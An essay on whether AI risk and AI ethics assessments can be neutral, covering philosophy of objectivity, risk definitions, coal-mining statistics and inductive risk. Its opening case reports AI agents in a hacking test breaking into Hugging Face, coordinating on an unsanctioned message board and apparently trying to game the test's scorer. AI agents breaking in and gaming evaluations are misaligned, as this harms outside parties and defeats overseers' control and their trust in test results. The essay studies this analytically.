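# Can Assessments of AI Risk and AI Ethics Be Free of Interpretive Frameworks?

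## What would a neutral assessment of AI risk or AI ethics be?

An assessment of AI risk is a judgement about how likely artificial intelligence is to cause some harm and how severe that harm would be, so a remote chance of catastrophe and a near-certain nuisance both count as risks. An ethical assessment is a judgement about whether an AI system, or some use of it, is morally acceptable. The AI safety research community focuses on dangerous capabilities and loss of human control, while the AI ethics community focuses on injustice and harms that AI already causes, though many researchers work on both. Philosophers and social scientists have argued for more than a century about whether judgements of this kind can be neutral, and much of the argument depends on what "neutral" means.

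### One break-in, several accounts

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. The agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, were undergoing a test of their hacking ability that should have kept them off the internet.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had become "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal and had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. OpenAI's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the break-in a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and evidence that capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI also concedes there that several safeguards it uses on its public products were not running during the test.

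The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It drew on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found one another on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators disagreed with OpenAI's July account of the motive, because the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

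In November, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state considered the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

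Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, went further than Bonta. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Khlaaf says it is convenient for OpenAI to credit its models with "autonomy or intent" they do not have, because that makes the product look powerful and the company blameless.

These people had much the same events in front of them, but they differ partly in their interpretive frameworks, which are the concepts, background assumptions, standards of evidence and values through which a person reads a question and its evidence. Concepts may be the easiest part to overlook. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to a description of the agents as a civilisation engaged in a conspiracy, because words like "thinking" and "wanting" bring in assumptions about sentience that nobody has argued for. Some frameworks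 combine several kinds of claim. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, openly offer their central statement, that AI is normal technology, as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

### Five steps in an assessment

A framework can enter an assessment at several points. Most assessments involve five steps, though the assessor may take some of them without noticing.

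1. Naming the harm. The assessor decides what would count as a bad outcome. At Hugging Face that could be the company's loss of private data, or it could be OpenAI's loss of control over its own agents, which would have been alarming even if they had taken nothing.
2. Choosing a measure. Bonta counts incidents and gets 80. METR counts agents and messages. In late July OpenAI compared severity, and reported that it had so far found nothing else on the same level. One measure makes the break-in look routine and another makes it look exceptional.
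3. Estimating a probability. After the incident OpenAI measured how prone a model was to compromise infrastructure during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold once the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. Anyone forecasting the next break-in has to judge which of those conditions future use will resemble.
4. Deciding that the evidence suffices. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They published a conclusion about motive anyway, with the word "seemed" in it. A more cautious team might have waited, and philosophers discuss the price of being wrong at this point under the name of inductive risk.
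5. Weighing the result. OpenAI put its largest planned training run of one kind on hold, at a significant cost to its research. California wants damages and a court order against such risky testing. Both responses set safety against other goods, and they strike the balance in different places.

An ethical assessment follows the same steps with a different emphasis. If a system already does harm, estimating the probability may only require counting how often the harm occurs, and nearly all the dispute is then about how to name the harm and how much weight to give it.

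A step is value-laden when it rests on a judgement about what is good, bad or important. Hardly anyone denies that naming a harm and weighing a result are value-laden. The main dispute is over the three steps between them, which look like ordinary empirical work.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

The most familiar meaning of neutrality is freedom from values, and its classic advocate is the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). Weber held that causal hypotheses are logically separate from a person's moral, political and aesthetic preferences, as the encyclopedia article *Social Science, Value Free* explains. Preferring a hypothesis does not make it true, and no set of facts obliges anyone to hold a particular preference. *The Methodology of the Social Sciences* defines value judgements as "practical evaluations" of things within human influence as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. OpenAI's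 remark that the incident "should never have occurred" is plainly a value judgement in this sense, but METR's finding on motive is not, and OpenAI's supporters and opponents could check that finding in the same way.

Weber accepted that research depends on values. A commitment to truth is itself a value, and the world contains too much detail to study without first deciding what matters. But he argued in *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy* that once researchers have chosen what to study, a sound proof in social science should hold even for a reader from another civilisation who feels nothing for the ideals behind the research. The modern value-free ideal, that moral and political values should play no part in deciding whether the evidence supports a claim, descends from this demand.

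Under Weber's scheme, a neutral assessment is harder to achieve for AI ethics than for AI risk. He held that evaluations are inescapably subjective and that science cannot tell people how to live, as Turner and Factor (1998) put it in *Weber, Max (1864–1920)*. A Weberian assessor could report which principles a hiring algorithm violates and the trade-offs of respecting them. An assessor who said that nobody should use the algorithm would be speaking as a citizen, without scientific authority.

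Being free of any point of view is much harder. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave this idea its usual name in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. For Nagel, objectivity comes in degrees. A person becomes more objective by stepping back from their view of the world and forming a new conception that includes both that view and the person who holds it. They can repeat this process, and each new conception depends less on their own makeup and position, moving toward a view from no position at all. Nagel thought this process leaves out something real, which is what an experience is like for the one who has it.

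The British philosopher Bernard Williams had reached a similar limit by a different argument in a 1978 book on Descartes. If two people represent the same thing differently and both have knowledge of it, he argued, then some wider picture of the world should include both representations and explain how each arose. The wider picture may have local quirks of its own, so the same reasoning applies to it. Repeating this process leads to what Williams called the "absolute conception" of the world. It describes the world as it is anyway, in terms that depend as little as possible on any observer's senses or interests, and explains how observers come to have their views. For example, it would describe light by its wavelength instead of its colour.

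An absolute description of the events of July 2026 would record only which machines sent which signals to which other machines. It could not use the words "break-in", "private" or "unauthorised", because only creatures with property and rules can make sense of them. A risk assessor who accepted this standard could not name the harm. This would not have troubled Williams much, since he held in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that science could hope to converge on an absolute conception but ethics could not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes the prospects of a view from nowhere as "fairly slim" even for science.

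A sentence can meet Weber's standard but fail Williams's. "The server went down on July 4" meets Weber's because it expresses neither approval nor disapproval, but it fails Williams's because a server is "down" only for someone who wanted to use it.

A third kind of neutrality is procedural, the kind expected of judges and referees. They may have opinions about the parties, but they apply the same rules to both sides and let neither side choose the outcome. California's complaint is partisan by design, so any neutrality in the case will come from the court. METR's investigation shows how many small decisions procedural neutrality involves. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, which they estimate was worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. The investigators also say they worried that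 harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry affected judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and none of it makes the findings false, but a reader who wants procedural neutrality has grounds to ask for a second investigation on different terms.

Procedures can also mix viewpoints instead of restraining them. In the preface to his essay on objectivity, Weber told readers that the editors of the journal he helped run disagreed even about method, and he offered their disagreement as a guarantee against a sectarian outlook. But they had to share certain fundamentals to take joint responsibility for the journal.

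Finally, a conclusion can be neutral in the sense that it is robust, meaning that it holds under every framework in a stated set. The opposite is framework dependence, the degree to which a conclusion would change if someone applied a different reasonable framework to the same evidence. For example, the conclusion that OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission holds under the frameworks of the company, METR, California and Khlaaf.

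METR's claim that the agents wanted to understand the scorer can be restated without attributing wants to software, which is what Khlaaf objects to. The restated claim is that the hypothesis "the agents were working to satisfy the scorer" predicts their behaviour better than the hypothesis "the agents were after the answers". The two hypotheses predict different things, because an agent that needs only the answer should stop once it has one. OpenAI still lists the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, but it also reports that many agents went on attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct answer, in the mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had got it. This favours METR's reading, which someone who rejects all talk of machine intent can accept in its restated form.

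Robustness has limits. It depends on which frameworks are in the set, and a robust claim can stop being robust when a new framework is added. All the frameworks may share a mistake. Robustness is also easy to achieve by saying very little, as in "AI could cause some harm."

### Changing the question and changing the answer

Frameworks influence an assessment before any evidence comes in, by determining what the assessor asks. METR asked what the agents did and why, and did not assess OpenAI's planned repairs. California asks whether a company broke state law. The answers can differ sharply in tone and still both be true, since the attack may have been foreseeable even though no human directed the agents. The choice of question can leave a true answer incomplete, but it cannot make that answer false. Incompleteness is still a serious fault when an assessor only asks questions that suit a sponsor.

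However, a framework does affect whether an assessment is true when it changes the answer to a question that both sides have agreed to ask. Suppose two assessors estimate the probability that a developer's agents will break into an outside company again within a year. One thinks the reasoning that agents write down is a good guide to what drives them, and the other thinks it is nearly worthless. They reach estimates of 70% and 20% from the same records. They cannot both have weighed the records correctly, unless "correctly" means something different for each of them.

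The first kind of influence is often mistaken for the second. OpenAI's hundredfold difference is an example. An assessor who tests the bare model and one who tests the model inside ChatGPT are asking different questions, so their answers are compatible. If each publishes a figure for "the risk from this model", readers will wrongly think the figures contradict each other and will probably blame bias.

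### Objectivist, pluralist and relativist answers

Objectivists hold that an assessment is right or wrong whatever framework the assessor uses. On this view, values may guide which dangers people study and what they do about them, but careful assessors can keep those values out of their risk estimates. Many objectivists extend this view to ethics, holding that if a system treats people unjustly, it does so whether or not the local culture objects.

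Pluralists hold that several frameworks can be reasonable at once and that there is no neutral standpoint from which to rank them all. Evidence and criticism still rule out many frameworks, and some conclusions hold under all the rest. Where the remaining frameworks lead to different conclusions, pluralists want assessors to say which one they used.

Relativists hold that an assessment is correct or incorrect only relative to a framework. If two assessors share all the evidence and still disagree about whether OpenAI's agents were dangerous, or whether the test was wrong, relativists say that each may be right by their own standards and that neither has missed any further fact. A well-known puzzle for relativism is whether it is itself correct only relative to a framework.

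## Can a risk be measured without first deciding what counts as harm?

Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became much safer by one measure of accidental death and more dangerous by another. The American psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Risk Game*, takes this example from the risk analysts Wilson and Crouch. It shows that measuring a risk involves a choice even when everyone agrees that the harm is death. Slovic gives no figures, but they are available in government records. Deaths and workforce size are from the Mine Safety and Health Administration's table *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, and tonnage is from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Coal Production, Selected Years, 1949-2011*.

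| Accidental deaths | 1950 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 643 | 260 | −60% |
| Per million tons of coal | 1.15 | 0.42 | −63% |
| Per 1,000 miners | 1.33 | 1.80 | +35% |

Deaths per ton of coal fell sharply because the average miner produced about 1,160 tons in 1950 and about 4,240 in 1970, but working in a mine was no safer than before.

"No safer" is a better description than "35% more dangerous", because deaths per miner fluctuate from year to year. Comparing 1951 with 1971 gives a 28% fall instead of a 35% rise. Averages over the five years around each date are 1.54 and 1.55 deaths per 1,000 miners, practically no change. *Fatality Rates and Regulatory Policies in Bituminous Coal Mining, United States, 1959-1981* (Weeks and Fox, 1983) likewise found no decline in fatality rates among underground miners from 1950 to 1969. Better statistics can show how much of the rise was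 noise, but not whether to divide deaths by tons or by miners.

Slovic thinks the right measure of risk depends on one's point of view. If the nation needs a certain amount of coal, deaths per ton is the more appropriate measure, while a labour leader may care more about deaths per worker. As early as 1927, Silverman's *Reuben Williams and His Brothers*, an article in an American labour magazine, accused statisticians of using tonnage to "cover up the wholesale slaughter" in the mines. Some of them may have been doing that, but a per-ton figure can be honest. It measures how many people die to produce a given amount of coal, while Silverman was asking what mining did to miners.

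Both measures also leave out deaths from disease. Black lung, which miners get from breathing coal dust, had caused or contributed to more than 75,000 deaths since 1968, according to federal figures in Legal Planet's *Killer Coal* (2015). Mining accidents killed about 3,900 people from 1968 to 2014, by MSHA's count. An assessor who counts only accident deaths therefore leaves out most of the deaths from coal mining before choosing what to divide by.

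Even a plain count of the dead involves a view about which deaths matter. As Slovic points out, measuring lost years of life gives more weight to the young. Counting every death once gives the old and the young the same weight. It also gives someone who chose a dangerous activity and profited from it the same weight as a bystander who got nothing. Equal weighting may well be right, but it is a moral position and needs the same kind of defence as unequal weighting.

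### Competing definitions of risk

Part of the trouble is that people use "risk" to mean several things. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists common technical meanings, including an unwanted event that may or may not happen, the cause of such an event, and its probability. A leak of medical records is a risk in the first sense, the chatbot that might leak them is a risk in the second, and "the risk is 1%" uses the third.

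Risk analysts usually mean something more exact. Since the Reactor Safety Study, an influential American report of 1975 on nuclear accidents, the standard technical meaning in many fields has been the expected value of the harm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. To calculate it, an analyst lists the possible bad outcomes, multiplies the probability of each by its severity, and adds up the results:

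risk = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

Here p stands for the probability of an outcome and s for its severity. Multiplying them requires no value judgment, but assigning the severities requires deciding how bad each outcome is. To put deaths and injuries on one scale, analysts must decide how many injuries are as bad as one death. Many count only deaths to avoid this decision, but that gives every other harm a weight of zero.

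People can also dispute whether adding up the products is the right way to measure risk. Suppose one AI system is certain to cause 10 deaths a year, and another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing 8 million. The expected number of deaths is 10 for the first and 8 for the second, so by the standard definition the first is riskier. Someone can fear the second more without making an arithmetic mistake, because they may think a catastrophe is worse than the sum of its deaths, or they may not trust the one-in-a-million figure. Defenders of expected value can answer that choosing the lowest expected harm tends to produce the least actual harm over a long run of independent risks. That is a good argument when the risks are road accidents, but it is weak for an event that could happen only once.

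Other definitions make the evaluation explicit. Aven (2010) lists "expected disutility" among rival definitions of risk, which replaces the amount lost with how bad the loss is for someone. *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain* (Aven and Renn, 2009) defines risk as uncertainty about the consequences of an activity, together with the severity of those consequences, "with respect to something that humans value". This differs from the standard definition in two ways. Uncertainty is broader than probability, so an assessor can report that the evidence is too thin for a trustworthy number. The assessor also has to name the thing that humans value before there is any risk to describe.

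In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) apply this definition to AI. They argue that nobody can perfectly predict what current models will do, and that this is true no matter who does the assessing. In this sense the risk exists objectively. But any description or measurement of it depends on the circumstances in which it was made, so they call measurements "inter-subjective at best", meaning that a group of assessors can share them but they don't hold from every standpoint.

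Slovic goes further in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), writing that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed". The coal figures support this if it means that people have to agree on a measure before they can say how large a risk is. They don't support the idea that the chance of a mine roof falling depends on what anyone thinks.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, argues that risk is both "fact-laden and value-laden". He rejects the view that physical facts alone determine risk and the view that risk is a social construction independent of those facts. He thinks each simplifies a complicated concept by leaving out half of it. An assessor who wants a single figure for the risk of working in a mine needs to know the state of the roof and also has to judge how a crushed hand compares with a death.

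### "Safe" as a thick concept

The philosopher Niklas Möller argues that "risk" and "safe" are thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. "Cruel" is a standard example, because calling a man cruel both describes how he treats people and condemns him for it. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on PHIL-RISK, a research project on the philosophy of risk, defends this account and adds that such concepts cannot be reduced to purely descriptive ones.

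The last point matters most for neutrality. If the description could be separated from the evaluation, assessors could report the description and leave the evaluation to someone else. This is possible with body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height. Two doctors who disagree about whether an index of 26 is unhealthy will still calculate the same number.

Möller argues that risk is different because value judgments affect the size of the risk as well as the later decision about whether to accept it. They most clearly affect how severe a harm is judged to be, but they also affect which events are counted. Some fatal car crashes are suicides, and it seems wrong to include them when comparing the safety of driving and flying, although they are physically just like other crashes. AI assessors have a similar problem with deliberate misuse. When a criminal uses a chatbot to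 plan a fraud, one assessor will count it as a harm from AI and another as a harm from criminals.

A third case concerns how harm is distributed. Cable barriers beside a road can save many people in cars while making a crash more dangerous for motorcyclists. Möller thinks it is at least reasonable to doubt that the road is safer, even if total deaths fall.

This last example is less convincing than the others. An assessor can report that total risk fell and that motorcyclists now bear more of it, and seems to lose nothing by not calling the result "safer". This doesn't work for severity, because no one can calculate a total without first deciding how many crushed hands are as bad as a death. Reporting several numbers instead of one can therefore remove some of the evaluation from a risk estimate, but choosing what goes into each number still requires some.

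None of this makes risk a matter of opinion. The PHIL-RISK summary concludes that the evaluative side of risk does not threaten its objective side, and many philosophers who think thick concepts can't be split into descriptive and evaluative parts also believe in objective moral truths. An objectivist about ethics can accept all of Möller's argument and still hold that some weightings of harm are correct, but must also accept that a risk assessor can't avoid deciding how to weigh harms.

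### Extinction, stagnation and "potential"

Assessors of coal mining risks at least agree that a miner's death is a bad outcome, but assessors of AI risks may disagree about which outcomes count as harm. The most important example is existential catastrophe, which covers both human extinction and a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most of the argument has been about the second part of that definition.

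In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp, who both worked at university centres that study existential risk, trace the field's usual definitions to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2013 he defined an existential risk as one that threatens the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the drastic and permanent destruction of its potential for "desirable future development". His list of ways this could happen includes failing to reach technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a future in which people live sustainably and as equals for a billion years, without major technological progress, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

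They think that few people would accept this and that it makes sense only within a set of views they call the techno-utopian approach. Its adherents see great value in moving beyond human biology, want to maximise total well-being in the universe, and give overwhelming weight to the far future. Someone who cares more about equality or virtue may see nothing catastrophic in a peaceful world without space travel.

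The choice of definition can greatly change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 2% chance of causing extinction, a 5% chance of producing a permanent world dictatorship, and an 8% chance of frightening people into a permanent ban on advanced technology, under which they live well. The forecaster could honestly give their P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, as 2% if they count only extinction, 7% if they add the dictatorship, or 15% if they also add the ban, without changing their mind about what might happen. In one forecasting dispute, the two sides' estimates came much closer together when the question covered more bad outcomes and a longer period. Cremer and Kemp note that the press repeatedly reports the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

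Ord also supplies the best-known answer to their objection. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the entire set of futures open to us, so nobody has to decide yet which future is best. Ord proposes that humanity first bring the risks down to a very low level and then take its time over that question, in what Ord calls the Long Reflection. This is a serious attempt at neutrality, because people with very different values all have a reason to keep their preferred future possible.

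Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't identify threats to our potential before we know what it is. Everyone who uses the definition already treats some futures, such as permanent dystopias, as losses, which requires a view about what makes a future good. Keeping every option open is impossible, since some exclude others. Someone who sees our potential in overcoming biological limits may see danger in slowing down technology, while someone else sees it in speeding technology up. Cremer and Kemp also complain that an abstract word like "potential" can hide an author's values. Bostrom's talk of technological maturity at least shows readers what they are being asked to accept.

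Ord's answer works well for extinction, which rules out every human future, and Cremer and Kemp largely concede this. They expect most people to agree, though for different reasons, that extinction is worth avoiding, and they say the same of a few other outcomes, such as a nuclear winter. Ord's answer works much less well for stagnation, because a life that some people consider good is one that others consider lost potential.

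Cremer and Kemp propose studying the probability of extinction and of global catastrophes separately from the ethics of possible futures, and clearly marking which risks look threatening under a broad range of values. This would make the numbers much easier to compare, but not value-free, and they say that risk analysis will always be partly value-laden. For example, a researcher who studies only extinction leaves permanent enslavement out of the estimate. "Extinction" is also ambiguous. If our descendants gradually replaced their bodies with machines, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, and some people would call that a catastrophe while Bostrom might call it a success.

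### What a machine has to be good at

Many forecasts of AI risk depend on when artificial general intelligence, or AGI, will arrive. The term loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, but forecasters need a more precise definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Defining AGI by economically valuable work makes the definition depend on what people pay for, and much of the work of raising children or looking after elderly parents is unpaid. A system could meet the definition without being able to do any of that unpaid work. Someone who thinks of intelligence mainly as good judgement, or as the ability to get on with other people, would want a different test and could expect AGI at a very different date.

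Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have argued that definitions of AGI depend on such choices, including definitions presented as purely technical. They make a similar argument about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, which they liken to IQ tests. For both kinds of test, someone has to decide which tasks to include and what counts as doing them well.

A score on a published benchmark is still a fact. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, critics of the benchmark have to accept that score, but they can dispute whether it shows that the model is intelligent. A risk assessor also has to judge whether the model is dangerous. A model with a poor score could be dangerous if it were good at one thing, such as breaking into computers. An assessor who only wants to know about danger might do better to name the particular abilities that worry them and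 leave out "general intelligence".

### The European Union's list

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into categories of risk, from "unacceptable" down to "minimal". In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) sets out the areas in which a system can count as "high-risk", including critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement, border control and the courts. The Act bans uses in the "unacceptable" category, such as social scoring and inferring people's emotions at work or school for anything other than medical or safety reasons.

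These categories depend mostly on what a system is for. Software that screens job applicants can be high-risk even if it rarely makes a mistake, because a mistake could keep someone out of a career. Lawmakers have already chosen the harms by the time the provider has to identify risks to health, safety or fundamental rights and estimate how likely they are. Fry draws on the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, who count deciding "to whom or what" a risk exists among the basic tasks of any risk-based regulator.

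Other values would give a different list. A parliament that cared only about deaths would keep power stations on the list and drop school admissions. One worried mainly about losing control of AI would sort systems by what they can do, regardless of where people use them. The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models partly do this.

Fry objects that the concept of risk, being normative, reproduces dominant ideas about whose interests matter and excludes marginalised groups. Fry is right that the concept is normative, since any list of harms puts some interests ahead of others. But such a list can favour the weak as easily as the strong, and this list covers systems that affect migrants, job applicants and people accused of crimes. To show that it excludes someone, a critic has to name a harm it leaves out. Fry's stronger objection is that the effects of some AI technologies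 are too uncertain for anyone to calculate their probability, so grading them as a "risk" implies a calculation that nobody has made.

A law can properly rest on values, since choosing which harms to prevent is a legislature's job. But it would be a mistake to read "high-risk" as a measurement and conclude that engineers have found exam-marking software to be more dangerous than software outside the list.

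### Once someone has fixed the measure

Objectivists can reasonably reply that although someone has to choose a measure, once the choice is declared, the resulting number is a fact that anyone can check. A mine owner and a union organiser working from the same records will both find that there were 0.42 accidental deaths for every million tons of coal in 1970. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) takes a similar position in *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's work. He argues that people make many mistakes about risk, so sensible law will follow the statistics, and that what matters most of the time is "actual risk".

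The reply secures a good deal. Anyone who knows how much coal the average miner produced can convert the owner's figure per ton into the organiser's figure per miner. Declaring a measure in advance exposes cheating, because an analyst who has done so can't quietly switch to a more flattering one. Comparing several declared measures also shows when the choice doesn't matter. Between 1970 and 1976, accidental deaths fell by 46% in total, 51% per ton and 65% per miner. The owner and the organiser could then agree that accidents had become less of a danger, and this is a robust claim across all three measures. (From 1973 the official workforce includes office staff, which flatters the rate per miner, but that rate had already fallen by almost half in 1972.)

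However, stating which measure was used doesn't show that it was the right one, and "actual risk" is ambiguous until someone chooses a measure. A lawmaker who took Sunstein's advice to follow the statistics would find that, from 1950 to 1970, one statistic had improved and another hadn't. Thresholds have the same problem. American employment practice treats a hiring process as suspect if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the group selected most often. Wilson and colleagues note that the 80% figure comes from legal precedent, with no evidence that it marks unfairness better than 70% or 90% would.

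Slovic remarks that whoever controls the definition of risk controls the "rational solution" to the problem, because each definition ranks a different option first. Slovic therefore wants the public to help choose the definition. Public participation seems fair for deciding what to count, but it would be a bad way to establish facts such as how many miners died.

Even after an assessor has chosen a measure, the wording of the result can change what people do with it. Slovic describes an experiment in which people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read that 68% of surgery patients were alive after a year, and others read that 32% were dead. Of those given the survival figures, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those given the death figures. The wording affected doctors as much as everyone else. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, so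 checking the figures would not have prevented the effect.

The objectivist reply is strongest for harms that have already happened, because an assessor can count them. Most of the argument about AI, however, concerns harms that may happen in the future. Even if two assessors agree to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 and define every word the same way, they have no outcomes to count. They still have to decide what the available evidence shows and how much of it is enough.

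## Do an assessor's values decide how much evidence is enough?

No amount of testing can prove that an AI system is safe, so at some point an assessor has to stop testing and give a verdict. The philosopher Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that choosing this point takes a moral judgment, and that making this judgment is part of a scientist's work. A verdict based on incomplete evidence carries inductive risk, which is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim.

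Rudner thought the usual arguments against value-free science were weak. Scientists may choose their topics for moral reasons, but that choice comes before the science starts. They also have prejudices, but they can try to suppress them. Rudner wanted an argument that would apply even to a perfect scientist, and it goes like this:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
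3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So making value judgments is part of a scientist's job.

Rudner's main examples came from factories. An inspector should be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can be much less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that was sure enough.

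Steps 2 and 3 are hard to dispute. The philosopher Isaac Levi questioned step 4, arguing that scientists accept hypotheses to find the truth, and that the rules of their discipline can fix how much evidence they need without reference to practical consequences. Many fields do have such a rule, calling a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as striking no more than 5% of the time. But a fixed rule still balances two kinds of error, and Rudner quotes a remark from a statistics textbook that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. A field that uses the same standard for poisons and belt buckles has made a choice that is hard to defend when lives depend on it.

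### Jeffrey's reply

Another American philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, disputed step 1 in 1956, arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to other people to act on them. One of his reasons was that a single hypothesis bears on many decisions, and a mistake would be more serious in some than in others. For example, 99% confidence that an AI model contains no hidden instructions planted by a hacker may be enough for a video game studio but not for a bank. Researchers who had to accept or reject the hypothesis would need to know every use that anyone might make of the model. If researchers instead report "99%", the studio and the bank can each decide whether that is enough.

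Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, shows how this division of labour could work. Let *p* be the probability that an AI system is dangerous. Let *a* be the loss from a false alarm (treating a safe system as dangerous) and *m* the loss from a missed danger (treating a dangerous system as safe). Each loss is how much worse the outcome is than if the verdict had been right.

Treating the system as dangerous is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × a. Treating it as safe is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so the expected cost is p × m. The first is lower when

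(1 − p) × a < p × m

Adding p × a to both sides gives a < p × (a + m). The rule is therefore to treat the system as dangerous when

p > a / (a + m)

Suppose two assessors agree that p is 5%. One thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, and the other thinks a missed danger is 99 times worse.

| Cost ratio (a : m) | Threshold | Expected cost of treating it as dangerous | Expected cost of treating it as safe | Verdict at p = 5% |
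|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 0.95 | 0.05 | Treat as safe |
| 1 : 99 | 1% | 0.95 | 4.95 | Treat as dangerous |

They reach opposite verdicts, and neither has misread the evidence.

The formula also shows when a disagreement about values doesn't affect the verdict. At a 5% probability of danger, the verdict changes when a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Two people who think it is 30 times and 3,000 times as bad will therefore both treat the system as dangerous. Disagreement about probability can also leave the verdict unchanged. With a threshold of 1%, estimates of 2% and 40% lead to the same verdict.

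Real decisions have more than two options, because a developer can also run more tests or release a system to a few customers first. The rule also minimises expected cost, so it shares the weakness of expected values for one-off events. And the cost ratio doesn't depend only on values. The second assessor may care no more about each death than the first does, but expect a missed danger to kill far more people.

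### Is a reported probability free of values?

The formula seems to favour Jeffrey, because it keeps p apart from the two costs. Rudner had already answered this objection in 1953. He argued that determining a probability to be p is itself accepting the hypothesis that it is p, so his argument applies to that hypothesis too. For example, an assessor publishing "5%" has to decide whether they have checked that figure carefully enough.

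A follower of Jeffrey can answer that being 5% confident is a state of mind, which people can be in without accepting any further hypothesis. That seems right about private beliefs, but publishing a figure is an action. This point comes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, and *From Model Performance to Claim* (Kou, 2024) applies it to machine learning. Researchers who want others to use their method can't just put "90%" in a conclusion. They have to say what the figure means, perhaps that the method will help with some social problem, and other people act on that claim.

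In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but repairs it for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of the repair concerns how advisers have to communicate. An adviser who must describe a risk as "low", "medium" or "high" has to round an estimate that falls near a boundary, and whether they should round up or down depends on which mistake would be worse.

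Douglas herself puts the value judgments earlier. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she recalls that philosophers once tried to protect science by separating the discovery of ideas from their justification, which was to rest on reason and evidence alone. She thinks this fails because scientists make many choices while they gather and interpret evidence, and each can lead to error. Her best-known example is slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the borderline slides as cancer raises the risk of a false alarm but lowers the risk of missing a real danger. The choice also affects any probability that someone later calculates from the slides.

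AI assessors face the same problem when they use software to flag suspicious behaviour. A more sensitive setting catches more real problems but also gives reviewers more false alarms to check. Smaller choices matter too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a "no". METR also thought the survey's sample was too small, and in a small sample a single answer can affect the result.

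Assessors can undo much of this by reporting more. A pathologist can list borderline slides separately, a developer can publish the error rates of its flagging software, and Anthropic could have reported the missing answer as missing. Readers who dislike a choice can then redo the calculation. But a large assessment involves thousands of choices, and nobody reports them all, so Douglas's objection still holds for the ones the assessor didn't think worth mentioning.

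### Betz's defence of the value-free ideal

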